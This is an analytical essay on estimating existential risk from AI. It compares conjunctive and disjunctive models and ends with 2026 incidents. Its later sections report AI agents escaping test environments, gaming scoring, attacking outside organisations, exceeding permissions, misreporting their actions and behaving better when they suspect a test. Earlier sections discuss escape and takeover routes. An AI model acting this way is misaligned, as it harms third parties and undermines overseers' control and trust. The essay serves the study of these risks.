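Elga and colleagues asked 783 people in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. Participants spread the money too evenly. They gave more to risks that money could easily reduce, but too little to those that humanity was least likely to survive. This may be another form of the bias towards equal splits that psychologists have found in probability estimates.

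Ord suggests that when nobody knows which risks are easiest to reduce, the world should instead spend on each risk in proportion to its contribution to total risk. *A Critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord doesn't justify this rule, and that its apparent source states it only as a conjecture. The rule does follow if the risks are small and each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of the original risk. The benefit of an extra dollar is then proportional to p/v, where p is the original risk and v is current spending, so the benefits are equal across risks when v is proportional to p. Under the assumption of Elga and colleagues, by contrast, spending the whole budget on one risk could be best. The choice of rule therefore depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish.

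Comparing gains in percentage points also treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* points out that a catastrophe that creates enormous suffering would be worse than one that only destroys humanity's potential. Reducing the risk of enormous suffering by one percentage point could therefore be worth more than reducing extinction risk by the same amount.

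### Replacement

Removing the smaller risk in Ord's example lowers the total risk by only one percentage point, because the larger risk would usually have caused a catastrophe anyway. This is an example of replacement, in which blocking one route leaves time for another to cause a catastrophe.

Conditional shares can hide how little preventing one catastrophe would reduce the total risk. Suppose a researcher is certain that a war will end civilisation in 2040, and equally certain that AI systems would otherwise take over in 2050. War then has a conditional share of 100% and takeover 0%. Yet preventing the war would not lower the risk of catastrophe this century. It would give people ten more years to prevent the takeover, which could still be very valuable.

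Multiplying a route's share by the total risk can therefore overstate the gain from removing it. The size of the error depends on the total. Write T for the total risk and s for the share of the route that people remove. If the routes are independent and their relative danger stays the same over time, then:

remaining risk = 1 − (1 − T)^(1 − s)

Surviving a long period of danger is like tossing a coin many times without getting tails. Removing a route with a share of 50% is like halving the number of tosses, so the new chance of survival is the square root of the old one. If the total risk is 10%, the chance of survival rises from 90% to about 94.9%, which leaves a risk of 5.1%. Subtracting the route's share would give almost the same answer, 5%. If the total risk is 90%, the chance of survival rises from 10% to only about 32%, which leaves a risk of 68%, whereas subtraction would give 45%.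 Replacement therefore matters most to people who already think a catastrophe is likely.

Blocking one route can also make another more likely. Suppose misaligned takeover and AI-enabled human takeover are independent and each have a probability of 5%, for a total of 9.75%. Engineers eliminate the first, but reliably obedient AI is more useful to a would-be dictator, so the probability of the second rises to 8%. The total falls by only 1.75 points. If the probability of the second rose to 12% instead, eliminating the first would increase the total risk.

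### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of how events could combine to cause a disaster, and it makes shared conditions easier to see. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the nuclear industry developed the method to study how whole systems fail. The disaster goes at the top, with its possible causes below. An AND gate means all the events beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. Analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that would cause the disaster.

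The earlier example with the arms race makes a small fault tree:

D = S ∧ (E1 ∨ E2 ∨ E3 ∨ E4 ∨ E5)

Here S is the arms race, and E1 to E5 are whatever else each route requires. The five minimal cut sets are {S, E1} to {S, E5}. Preventing S is enough to avoid the disaster because S belongs to all five sets, while preventing E1 breaks only one.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a much larger tree for one route, in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. The top gate is an AND. The AI must become powerful enough to dominate the world, and it must use that power to cause a catastrophe. This requires six conditions:

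- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains enough power to dominate the world.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nobody deters it from acting on them.

At this level the tree is conjunctive, like Carlsmith's model. The OR gates are further down. For instance, people might build a seed AI by creating a new design, by copying a human brain into software, or in some other way. Copying a brain needs an AND gate, since engineers would have to scan the brain, digitize the scan and run it as a simulation.

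Adding ways to meet one condition has a limited effect on the risk. If ten projects made it certain that somebody would build a seed AI, the probability of catastrophe still couldn't exceed the probability that containment fails. Sotala's argument that more projects mean more chances of failure is therefore strongest if each project could also meet the other conditions.

It isn't always clear whether an OR gate or an AND gate is correct. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on the AI's self-improvement fail or if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence. But in the next sentence they say that the AI gains its decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent and nobody contains it, which would be an AND. If each failure had a 50% probability and the two were independent, the OR gate would give 75% and the AND gate 25%. The AND seems to fit their story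 better, because an AI that never became superintelligent would not gain the advantage.

In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum deliberately leave the type of gate open, using the label "AND/OR?". They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that remain stable as the AI improves itself. Any one of the four might be enough, in which case the AI becomes unsafe only if all of them fail. Or the AI might need all four, because safe goals are useless if they later change, in which case one failure is enough to make it unsafe. If each measure had an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability of an unsafe AI would be about 6% in the first case and 94% in the second. Barrett and Baum suggest giving a probability to each version of the gate. Someone who found the two versions equally likely would then get 50%, which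 is far from the probability under either version.

The tree also has arrows for measures that could change the probabilities. One such measure is a review board that examines risky AI research. The board could discourage people from building each type of seed AI and require projects to have some form of containment, so it affects several parts of the tree.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments set up an effective board. With the board, there is a 10% chance that somebody builds a seed AI and a 10% chance that its developers use no containment. Without it, both probabilities are 50%. Assume that the two events are independent once it is known whether the board exists. Each event has an overall probability of 30%, so treating them as fully independent would give a 30% × 30% = 9% chance of both. The correct figure is:

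0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 13%

The shared cause raises the chance that both events happen, but lowers the chance that at least one does from 51% to 47%. Ignoring a common cause like this can therefore make a conjunctive model understate the risk and a disjunctive model overstate it.

Barrett and Baum did not quantify their tree because many of the values were highly uncertain. Some of its conditions also have opposing effects on the risk. For example, they note that a seed AI built earlier might improve itself more slowly and be easier to contain, but developers would have had less time to learn how to make it safe. Without probabilities, the tree can't show whether a delay would reduce the risk.

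Their model also covers only catastrophes caused by a superintelligence, and they assume that losing control to one is not in itself a catastrophe. A tree for total risk would need an OR gate above theirs, with further branches for war, human takeover and the other routes. A condition such as weak regulation could appear in several of these branches. Analysts would have to treat it as the same event in each, because treating the appearances as independent would hide the connection between the routes.

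## The dispute over disjunctive and conjunctive models

In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith used a conjunctive model to estimate that misaligned AI had about a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. The following year, Nate Soares of MIRI put the risk from misaligned AI above 90% within our lifetimes and described it as disjunctive. Both models concern the same route to catastrophe, misaligned takeover, and most of the gap between the estimates comes from how likely Carlsmith and Soares consider the individual steps, rather than from the form of their models.

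### Sotala's alternatives to the standard story

In the standard story, a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala's 2018 chapter, which he summarised in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, looks for alternatives to each part of this story.

The first part is how much power the AI needs. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to dominate the world completely. Sotala added a lower level, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning a risk of serious damage worldwide with ten million or more deaths.

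An AI could reach this lower level without being superintelligent. It would need only what Sotala calls a crucial capability, such as skill at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. How much skill it needs depends on the defences against it. For example, an AI that designs viruses is less dangerous in a world that can produce a new vaccine within weeks. Sotala also points out that whoever controls a nuclear arsenal needs only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war.

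A disaster that killed ten million people would not itself be an existential catastrophe. Sotala suggests that it could lead to one by weakening institutions and making it harder for countries to cooperate, so that the next AI to get out of control would do even more damage. This route has an extra step, whose probability must also be estimated.

The AI must also become free to act. It might escape by persuading someone to help or by exploiting a technical weakness. Its owners might release it to make money, to commit a crime, or because they trust it or think it deserves freedom. Someone close to death might release an AI in the hope of a cure. Or the AI might stay officially confined while a company follows all its advice, because the advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. Perfect computer security would prevent only some of these cases.

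Finally, when an AI turns against people may depend on how many AIs there are. A single AI would have reason to wait until it was sure to win. If there are several, each runs the risk that another will act first, so one of them might attempt a takeover even with a slim chance of success.

Sotala builds his example scenarios by choosing one option for each part, so the model is disjunctive within each part but conjunctive overall:

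D = (some way to gain power) ∧ (some way to gain freedom) ∧ (the AI acts against people)

Suppose an AI has four ways to gain power and three ways to gain freedom, each with an independent 20% chance of success. It then has a 59% chance of gaining power and a 49% chance of gaining freedom. If it also has an independent 10% chance of acting against people, the total risk is 0.59 × 0.49 × 0.10 ≈ 2.9%. Blocking one of the three ways to freedom lowers the risk to 2.1%, while ensuring that the AI would never act against people lowers it to zero.

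Sotala is therefore right that closing one way to power or freedom leaves the others open. But twelve combinations of power and freedom aren't twelve separate routes, because they all depend on an AI that acts against people.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* public in April 2021. Its argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

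| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
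| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, for example over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The premises don't have to be statistically independent. If one makes the next more likely, the next premise's probability should already reflect this.

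Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Modest changes to the probabilities of the premises can cause an increase of this size. For example, raising the third from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55% would bring the product to about 10.6%.

Carlsmith's estimate also covers only part of the risk he sees from AI. He described his subject as a very specific type of worry and said there were many other ways to be worried about AI. Even for the dangers he had in mind, the product may be too low, because a catastrophe could happen without satisfying all six premises. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the report, Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for such cases. In the same newsletter, Rohin Shah gave his own estimate, which he had made by assigning probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's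 numbers. He got 3%, then decided that he had underestimated the fourth premise and that about 4% would be better.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares agreed the risk was at least 5% but thought that estimate much too low. He has also warned against the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many stages and giving each too low a probability.

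Suppose a friend has booked a flight from London to New York. To arrive on Friday, she must wake up on time, reach the airport, get through security and board the plane, and the plane must land safely. If each of these five stages has a 90% chance of success, she has only a 59% chance of arriving (0.9⁵), even though 90% may seem generous. At 99% per stage, her chance would be 95%.

People can underestimate the probability of a multi-stage outcome in several ways. They may hesitate to give any stage a probability as high as 99%. They may forget to estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones went well. For example, a traveller who has got through security is very likely to board. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome, such as a later flight that still arrives on Friday.

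Carlsmith wrote an appendix to guard against this problem. When he restated his argument with three premises instead of six, he still got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises did not produce the result, since he already knew his first answer. A better test would give the six-premise version to one group and the three-premise version to another. Shah used the same six premises to reach his estimate of 3% to 4%, so any bias they cause could have affected him too.

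Long chains may also make the risk look higher than it probably is. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages are misleading when people are very unsure about the probability of each stage. For example, in a chain of two stages, each stage's true probability might be equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The average for each is 50%, so the average risk is 25%. But the true risk is 1% in a quarter of cases, 9% in half and 81% in the remaining quarter, so there is a 75% chance that it is below 10%.

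Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3%. This helps in deciding what to investigate, because finding out which kind of world we live in would be very valuable. Someone who has to act now should still use the average, which in the example means betting as if the catastrophe had a 25% chance.

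### Soares's case for ruin

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares responded to people who thought he saw catastrophe as a small target that humanity would somehow manage to hit. He considers survival the small target. He lists what has to go right in three groups:

- The state of the world. There must be a way of using early AI systems that prevents the world's destruction. A leading organisation must know of it and accept it, and must have enough time to carry it out without governments getting in the way.
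- Technical alignment. Researchers must notice every deadly problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an artificial general intelligence to study.
- The organisations that build the AI. They must care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and avoid splitting up or leaking their technology.

If survival requires all three, failure in any one group is enough for ruin, so ruin is disjunctive. Carlsmith's model has the same structure with the outcomes swapped. It lists conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe, and the catastrophe is avoided if any of them fails. Soares's model is therefore open to the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, since a long list of requirements can make survival look unlikely.

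Soares raises this objection himself and concedes that the requirements are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He also admits that very good technical solutions might make some of the other requirements unnecessary.

The correlation can make a large difference. Suppose each of the three groups has a 30% chance of going right. If they are independent, humanity has a 2.7% chance of survival. Now suppose that there is a 25% chance that humanity proves competent, in which case each group goes right with a probability of 90%, and that otherwise the probability is 10%. Each group still has an overall chance of 30%, but the chance of survival rises to:

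0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ ≈ 18%

Soares's confidence therefore depends heavily on his low opinion of humanity's competence. He cites the American response to COVID-19, saying that the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. But the pandemic is mixed evidence, since governments also helped companies develop vaccines in under a year.

Soares's essay lists different ways that efforts to prevent misaligned takeover could fail. If researchers can't solve alignment, or a company leaks its technology to a careless rival, the result is misaligned takeover. The 2020 survey, by contrast, asked about different catastrophes, such as a takeover and a war. Someone could therefore agree with everything in Soares's essay and still give misaligned takeover a conditional share of nearly 100%.

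Soares leaves misuse out of his estimate. He expects that people who met all the requirements on his list would also be reasonable enough to keep the remaining risks fairly small. His essay therefore doesn't support the view that several kinds of catastrophe are likely, although its title uses the word "disjunctive".

A commenter called titotal objected that Soares treated it as almost certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. The risk of ruin is at most the probability that such an AI appears multiplied by the probability that it then wins. If these were 95% and 50%, the risk would be at most 47.5%. To reach 90%, Soares needs both probabilities to be high.

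Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, defended the premise. He argued that human brains did not evolve to do science and that the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in under a second. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and in about 72 hours surpassed what people had learned in 2,500 years. He concluded that at least one early system would be capable of defeating humanity if people failed to solve alignment. By "early" he meant built within about five years of the first system that could do all the work of human engineers in at least one hard science.

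Bensinger accepted that AI's success at Go did not prove it would have similar success in sciences that depend on physical data. The difference matters because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of practice games, while an AI can't practise taking over the world by repeatedly fighting real armies. His reply makes it plausible that AI could become much better than people at science, but it doesn't justify near certainty that such a system would win a conflict with them. That would also depend on how much equipment it controlled, how soon people noticed, and whether other AI systems helped them.

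### Stories in which humanity survives

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), also start from survival, but treat it as disjunctive. They describe four ways for humanity to avoid destruction by AI, any one of which would be enough:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
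- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

"Alignment" here differs slightly from intent alignment, since an obedient AI might destroy humanity on its owner's orders. The philosophers use "destruction" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude cases where AI governs people but leaves them largely free in their private lives.

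They compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that disaster strikes only if it gets through every slice. To estimate its probability, one multiplies the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on. If each layer has the same chance of failing, the results are:

| Chance that each layer fails | Chance of destruction |
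|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1⁴ = 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.5⁴ = 6.25% |
| 90% | 0.9⁴ ≈ 65.6% |

An optimist who uses the first row and a pessimist who uses the last differ by a factor of nine on the chance that each layer fails, but by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply the factor of 6,561 to the chance of survival, which differs only about threefold (99.99% against 34.4%).

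They argue that few people can reasonably put the risk below 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of success still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk under 5%, this person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then save humanity. Because the estimate covers a few thousand years, that confidence has to extend to systems far more capable than the first dangerous ones.

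In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc criticises their reasons for doubting the alignment story. One reason was that AI systems would have goals that conflict with people's. Svarc answers that nation-states have conflicting goals too, but conflict alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Another was that power is useful for almost any goal. Svarc accepts this but distinguishes wanting some power from wanting ever more of it whatever the consequences. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it may not be in his interest to keep gathering more.

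Svarc also finds the evidence from training failures weak. In one of the studies that Cappelen and colleagues cite, a language model learned to ask for the value of a variable even when it already had all the values it needed, which is very different from wanting to destroy humanity.

In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they are sympathetic to the first two points, but never claimed that alignment was very unlikely to succeed. They add that states keep the peace partly by deterring one another, which works only when their powers are roughly comparable. People, they argue, may be unable to deter a much more powerful AI. They also point to newer tests in which models tried to avoid oversight or hide their aims. So the dispute is about how likely one layer is to fail. If the other three layers each have a 50% chance of failing, lowering alignment's chance of failing from 50% to 20%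 reduces the risk from 6.25% to 2.5%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, questions whether 50% is a neutral starting point. Suppose half of the probability that oversight succeeds comes from methods that use aligned AI to watch other AI. These methods are unavailable once alignment has failed, so oversight then has a 25% chance of success instead of 50%. The risk rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%, a 50% increase (Grossi gives 33%).

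Grossi also shows how the same approach can lower the calculated risk. If someone adds "other survival stories" as a fifth layer with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to about 3.1%. If that layer turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, it falls to about 0.4%. The result changes only because the list is longer, not because the person has learned anything that makes AI safer. This is a good reason to treat 6.25% as an illustration of how the model works rather than an estimate of the risk.

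The model also assumes that the layers don't interfere with one another. Grossi imagines that an AI accident leads to a ban on research, and the field loses its funding. A powerful AI appears anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people's methods for controlling it are out of date. In this scenario, the attempt at a cultural plateau has made oversight more likely to fail.

### Combining chains and routes

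In another reply to Cappelen and colleagues, Dung suggests combining their approach with Carlsmith's. A list of ways to be destroyed will probably leave some out, so it tends to give a lower bound on the risk. A list of ways to survive will also be incomplete, so it gives an upper bound. For example, it might leave out a scenario in which people control none of the powerful AI systems, but the many systems prevent one another from seizing the world.

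Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that their estimate is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare their method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or the lack of a babysitter. The list is incomplete, but if the friend doesn't come, the reason is probably on it. The comparison seems too reassuring, because we know from experience why people miss parties, and nobody has any experience of surviving extremely powerful AI.

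Dung's method also provides a way to check estimates for consistency. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% and gave each of the four layers a 50% chance of failing would have a lower bound above their upper bound. Unless the two calculations covered different outcomes, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

But the survival stories give an upper bound only for catastrophes caused by extremely powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that competition over AI could lead the United States and China into a nuclear war before anyone built such a system. A technical plateau would not prevent this war. A bound on the total risk therefore has to leave room for other routes, each with conditions of its own:

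D = (A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4) ∨ (B1 ∧ B2 ∧ B3 ∧ B4) ∨ (C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 ∧ C4)

A, B and C might stand for misaligned takeover, war and AI-enabled human takeover. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier steps on its route have happened, each route has a probability of 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. If the routes are independent, then:

total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.0625)³ ≈ 17.6%

Someone who studied only route A would report 6.25%. Someone who listed all three routes but forgot that each had four steps might give each route 50%, for a total of 87.5%. The 17.6% figure is also correct only if the routes are independent. If they shared their first three steps and only the last were separate, the total would be about 10.9%.

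*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides omnicide, an event that kills all or almost all humans, into five pathways that cover every case. Either no one intends the killing, or the intent belongs to a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. Humanity must prevent all five to survive. This is true by definition, as Critch and Tsimerman note, and it doesn't show that any of the five is likely. Estimating the likelihood of each pathway still requires assigning probabilities to a chain of steps.

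*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses such a partly disjunctive model. It combines the probability of each category of catastrophe with the probability that humanity could recover. It estimates that an existential catastrophe is about as likely if people keep control of artificial general intelligence as if they lose it. If this were right, keeping control would hardly reduce the risk. The estimates are rough and concern events that have never happened, so the paper is more useful for showing what a nested model can reveal than for establishing the size of the risk.

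### What remains in dispute

Since both forms can describe the same route, choosing between them doesn't settle how large the risk is. A conjunctive model can give a high probability. Six steps at 95% each multiply to about 74%, and six at a little over 98% each multiply to Soares's 90%. A disjunctive model gives a low probability if each of its routes is improbable enough.

The models differ in how they treat futures that nobody has thought of. Carlsmith's calculation counts any future that breaks one of his premises as safe, even if it contains a danger he didn't consider, while Soares's counts any future that lacks one of his requirements as ruin, even if people find another way to survive. Soares makes a small allowance for this, since he accepts that his whole model might be wrong and that scientists might, for example, first learn to copy human brains into computers. Dung's bounds make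 these opposite assumptions visible but can't show which is closer to the truth.

Several disagreements about misaligned takeover would remain even if everyone used the same model. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that avoiding unintended power-seeking would be much harder than building attractive but dangerous systems, whereas Soares expects us to fail at the technical problem unless a great deal goes right. They also differ on whether people would correct early failures. Carlsmith's fifth premise implies a 60% chance that harmful power-seeking stops short of disempowering humanity, while Soares considers it wishful thinking that a warning would make people take the danger seriously.

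Whether AI risk as a whole is disjunctive is a separate question. It depends on whether war, human takeover and gradual disempowerment each have a substantial probability of leading to existential catastrophe by their own routes. Carlsmith left such routes for others to assess, and Soares expected misuse to be a moderate problem if the rest went well. Neither of their estimates measures how much risk would remain if misaligned takeover became impossible.

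### Changed arguments and an unchanged conclusion

Adamczewski observed in 2019 that the arguments for AI risk had changed while the conclusion had stayed the same. This might be a sign of rationalisation, in which people settle on a conclusion first and then look for reasons to support it. A disjunctive view makes rationalisation harder to detect, because refuting one of the arguments for the view never refutes the view itself.

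In a footnote, Carlsmith accepts that there has been some shift but says the central idea has stayed fairly constant, at least for him and others he knows: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and with the wrong goals they might have reason to disempower people. He doesn't think this argument depends on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. His reply works well for misaligned takeover, since his six premises don't require such a jump. It doesn't cover war or misuse, which are different dangers rather than new versions of the old argument.

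For the disjunctive view as a whole, one can ask whether people adjusted their estimates when individual arguments failed. If someone assigns a 5% probability to each of three independent routes to catastrophe, the total risk is 14.3%. If an objection refutes one route, the total should fall to 9.75%. It should return to 14.3% only if the person finds evidence for another route that is about as probable. Someone whose estimate never changes, whatever happens to the arguments, isn't basing it on them.

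The conclusion that AI safety deserves priority is too coarse for this test. Someone whose estimate fell from 30% to 10% would have changed their mind a lot but would probably still want more safety research. Most respondents to the 2020 survey had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario, but that estimate was a conditional share, so the change doesn't show whether they had also lowered their estimate of the total risk.

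New arguments also deserve less weight if people were looking for them. Suppose safety researchers would find a plausible new route 90% of the time if AI were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't. Finding one is then 1.5 times as likely if AI is dangerous, so it should raise a 10% belief that AI is dangerous only to about 14%. The details of the route could justify a bigger change if they held up under scrutiny by people with no stake in the answer. Adamczewski's observation is therefore a reason to examine each route separately and give little weight to how many there are.

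## What tests and incidents show about the routes and their shared causes

In 2026, AI systems broke out of their testing environments and attacked outside organisations without anyone telling them to. These incidents give some real-world support to the argument for misaligned takeover. The evidence for the other routes is mostly tests, simulations and arguments. No incident on any route has come close to an existential catastrophe.

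| Route | Main evidence so far | What has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Real incidents and test results | AI systems keeping control of anything important against human opposition |
| Misuse | Test results and developers' own risk ratings | An AI-assisted attack that threatened civilisation |
| War | Simulated crises and argument | A major war that AI caused or made much worse |
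| AI-enabled human takeover | Argument, with some preconditions already visible | A seizure of power that relied on obedient AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Argument | A lasting loss of human influence over an economy or state |

The routes also share some causes, including competition, weak security and weak institutions, so they are probably not statistically independent.

### Misaligned takeover

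In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and meant to keep most of them apart from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

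The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They soon found a way to work out the answers, but thought the scoring program might also check how they had got them. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the program worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack did nothing for their scores. Difficult tasks contributed to the problem. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

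Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect information and access that might help the group. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, since agents with harmless goals gathered resources because they seemed useful. But the agents' aims were limited. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A few refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical.

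The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI began stopping the tests after a security alert on 19 July. To take over, AI systems would have had to survive that response, gain control of something people depended on, such as an army or the development of later AI systems, and keep it while people tried to take it back. The incident shows that agents can escape a badly guarded test, but not that they could do any of these things.

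OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. It also concluded that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. These findings suggest that existing safeguards could have prevented the attack, and they show that a leading company can fail to use effective safeguards it already has. However, the findings come from OpenAI, and the independent investigators did not assess the safeguards.

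Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* also reports that OpenAI agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and targeted the websites of two US government bodies.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, interprets such failures in his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is related to the task. The model may take a forbidden shortcut, but it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated long-term goal. If he's right, developers can use one AI system to watch another, because the two share no secret aim.

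The Hugging Face incident fits the first part of this description, because the agents were after a better score. The second part is less certain, because agents with different tasks cooperated and adopted goals from one another. Still, when OpenAI ran its AI monitors on the records afterwards, the monitors flagged the activity very effectively, which supports Barak's view that AI can monitor AI for now.

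In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. These are the faults that would matter most in a system with access to something dangerous, but OpenAI found them before release.

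The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was not permitted and went ahead anyway. The institute cautioned that OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off and that the model may have behaved differently if it realised the exercise was a simulation.

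Other results have improved. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with deliberately weak barriers, and most of the scenarios could be solved only by getting past those barriers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 got past them in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of a test more often than earlier models did. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse when it doesn't suspect one, so these figures probably overstate the improvement, though nobody knows by how much.

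In its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the recent incidents. It kept the estimate at "low" for Mythos 5.2.

AI systems also do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement on its own scale. Barak argues that when systems help build the next generation, misalignment will probably grow or shrink rather than stay constant. If it grew by 10% with each generation, it would be about 2.6 times as large after ten generations (1.1¹⁰), and if it shrank by 10% each time, it would fall to about a third (0.9¹⁰). Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink but says this remains to be seen.

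### Misuse

The main evidence on misuse comes from developers' assessments of how dangerous their models are. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this.

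Anthropic decided against CB-2 again in November, for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes some of the evidence. Teams of specialists used the model on demanding scientific problems, and graders estimated that repeating their work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have changed the decision.

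OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical risks and "Critical", its top level, for cybersecurity, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also by Mowshowitz. These ratings describe what a model might help someone do and aren't evidence that anyone has done it.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with biological work in a laboratory. Its main result was that novices with AI did not do significantly better than those without. This is a reason to doubt that a model's good answers about biology translate directly into practical skill for its users.

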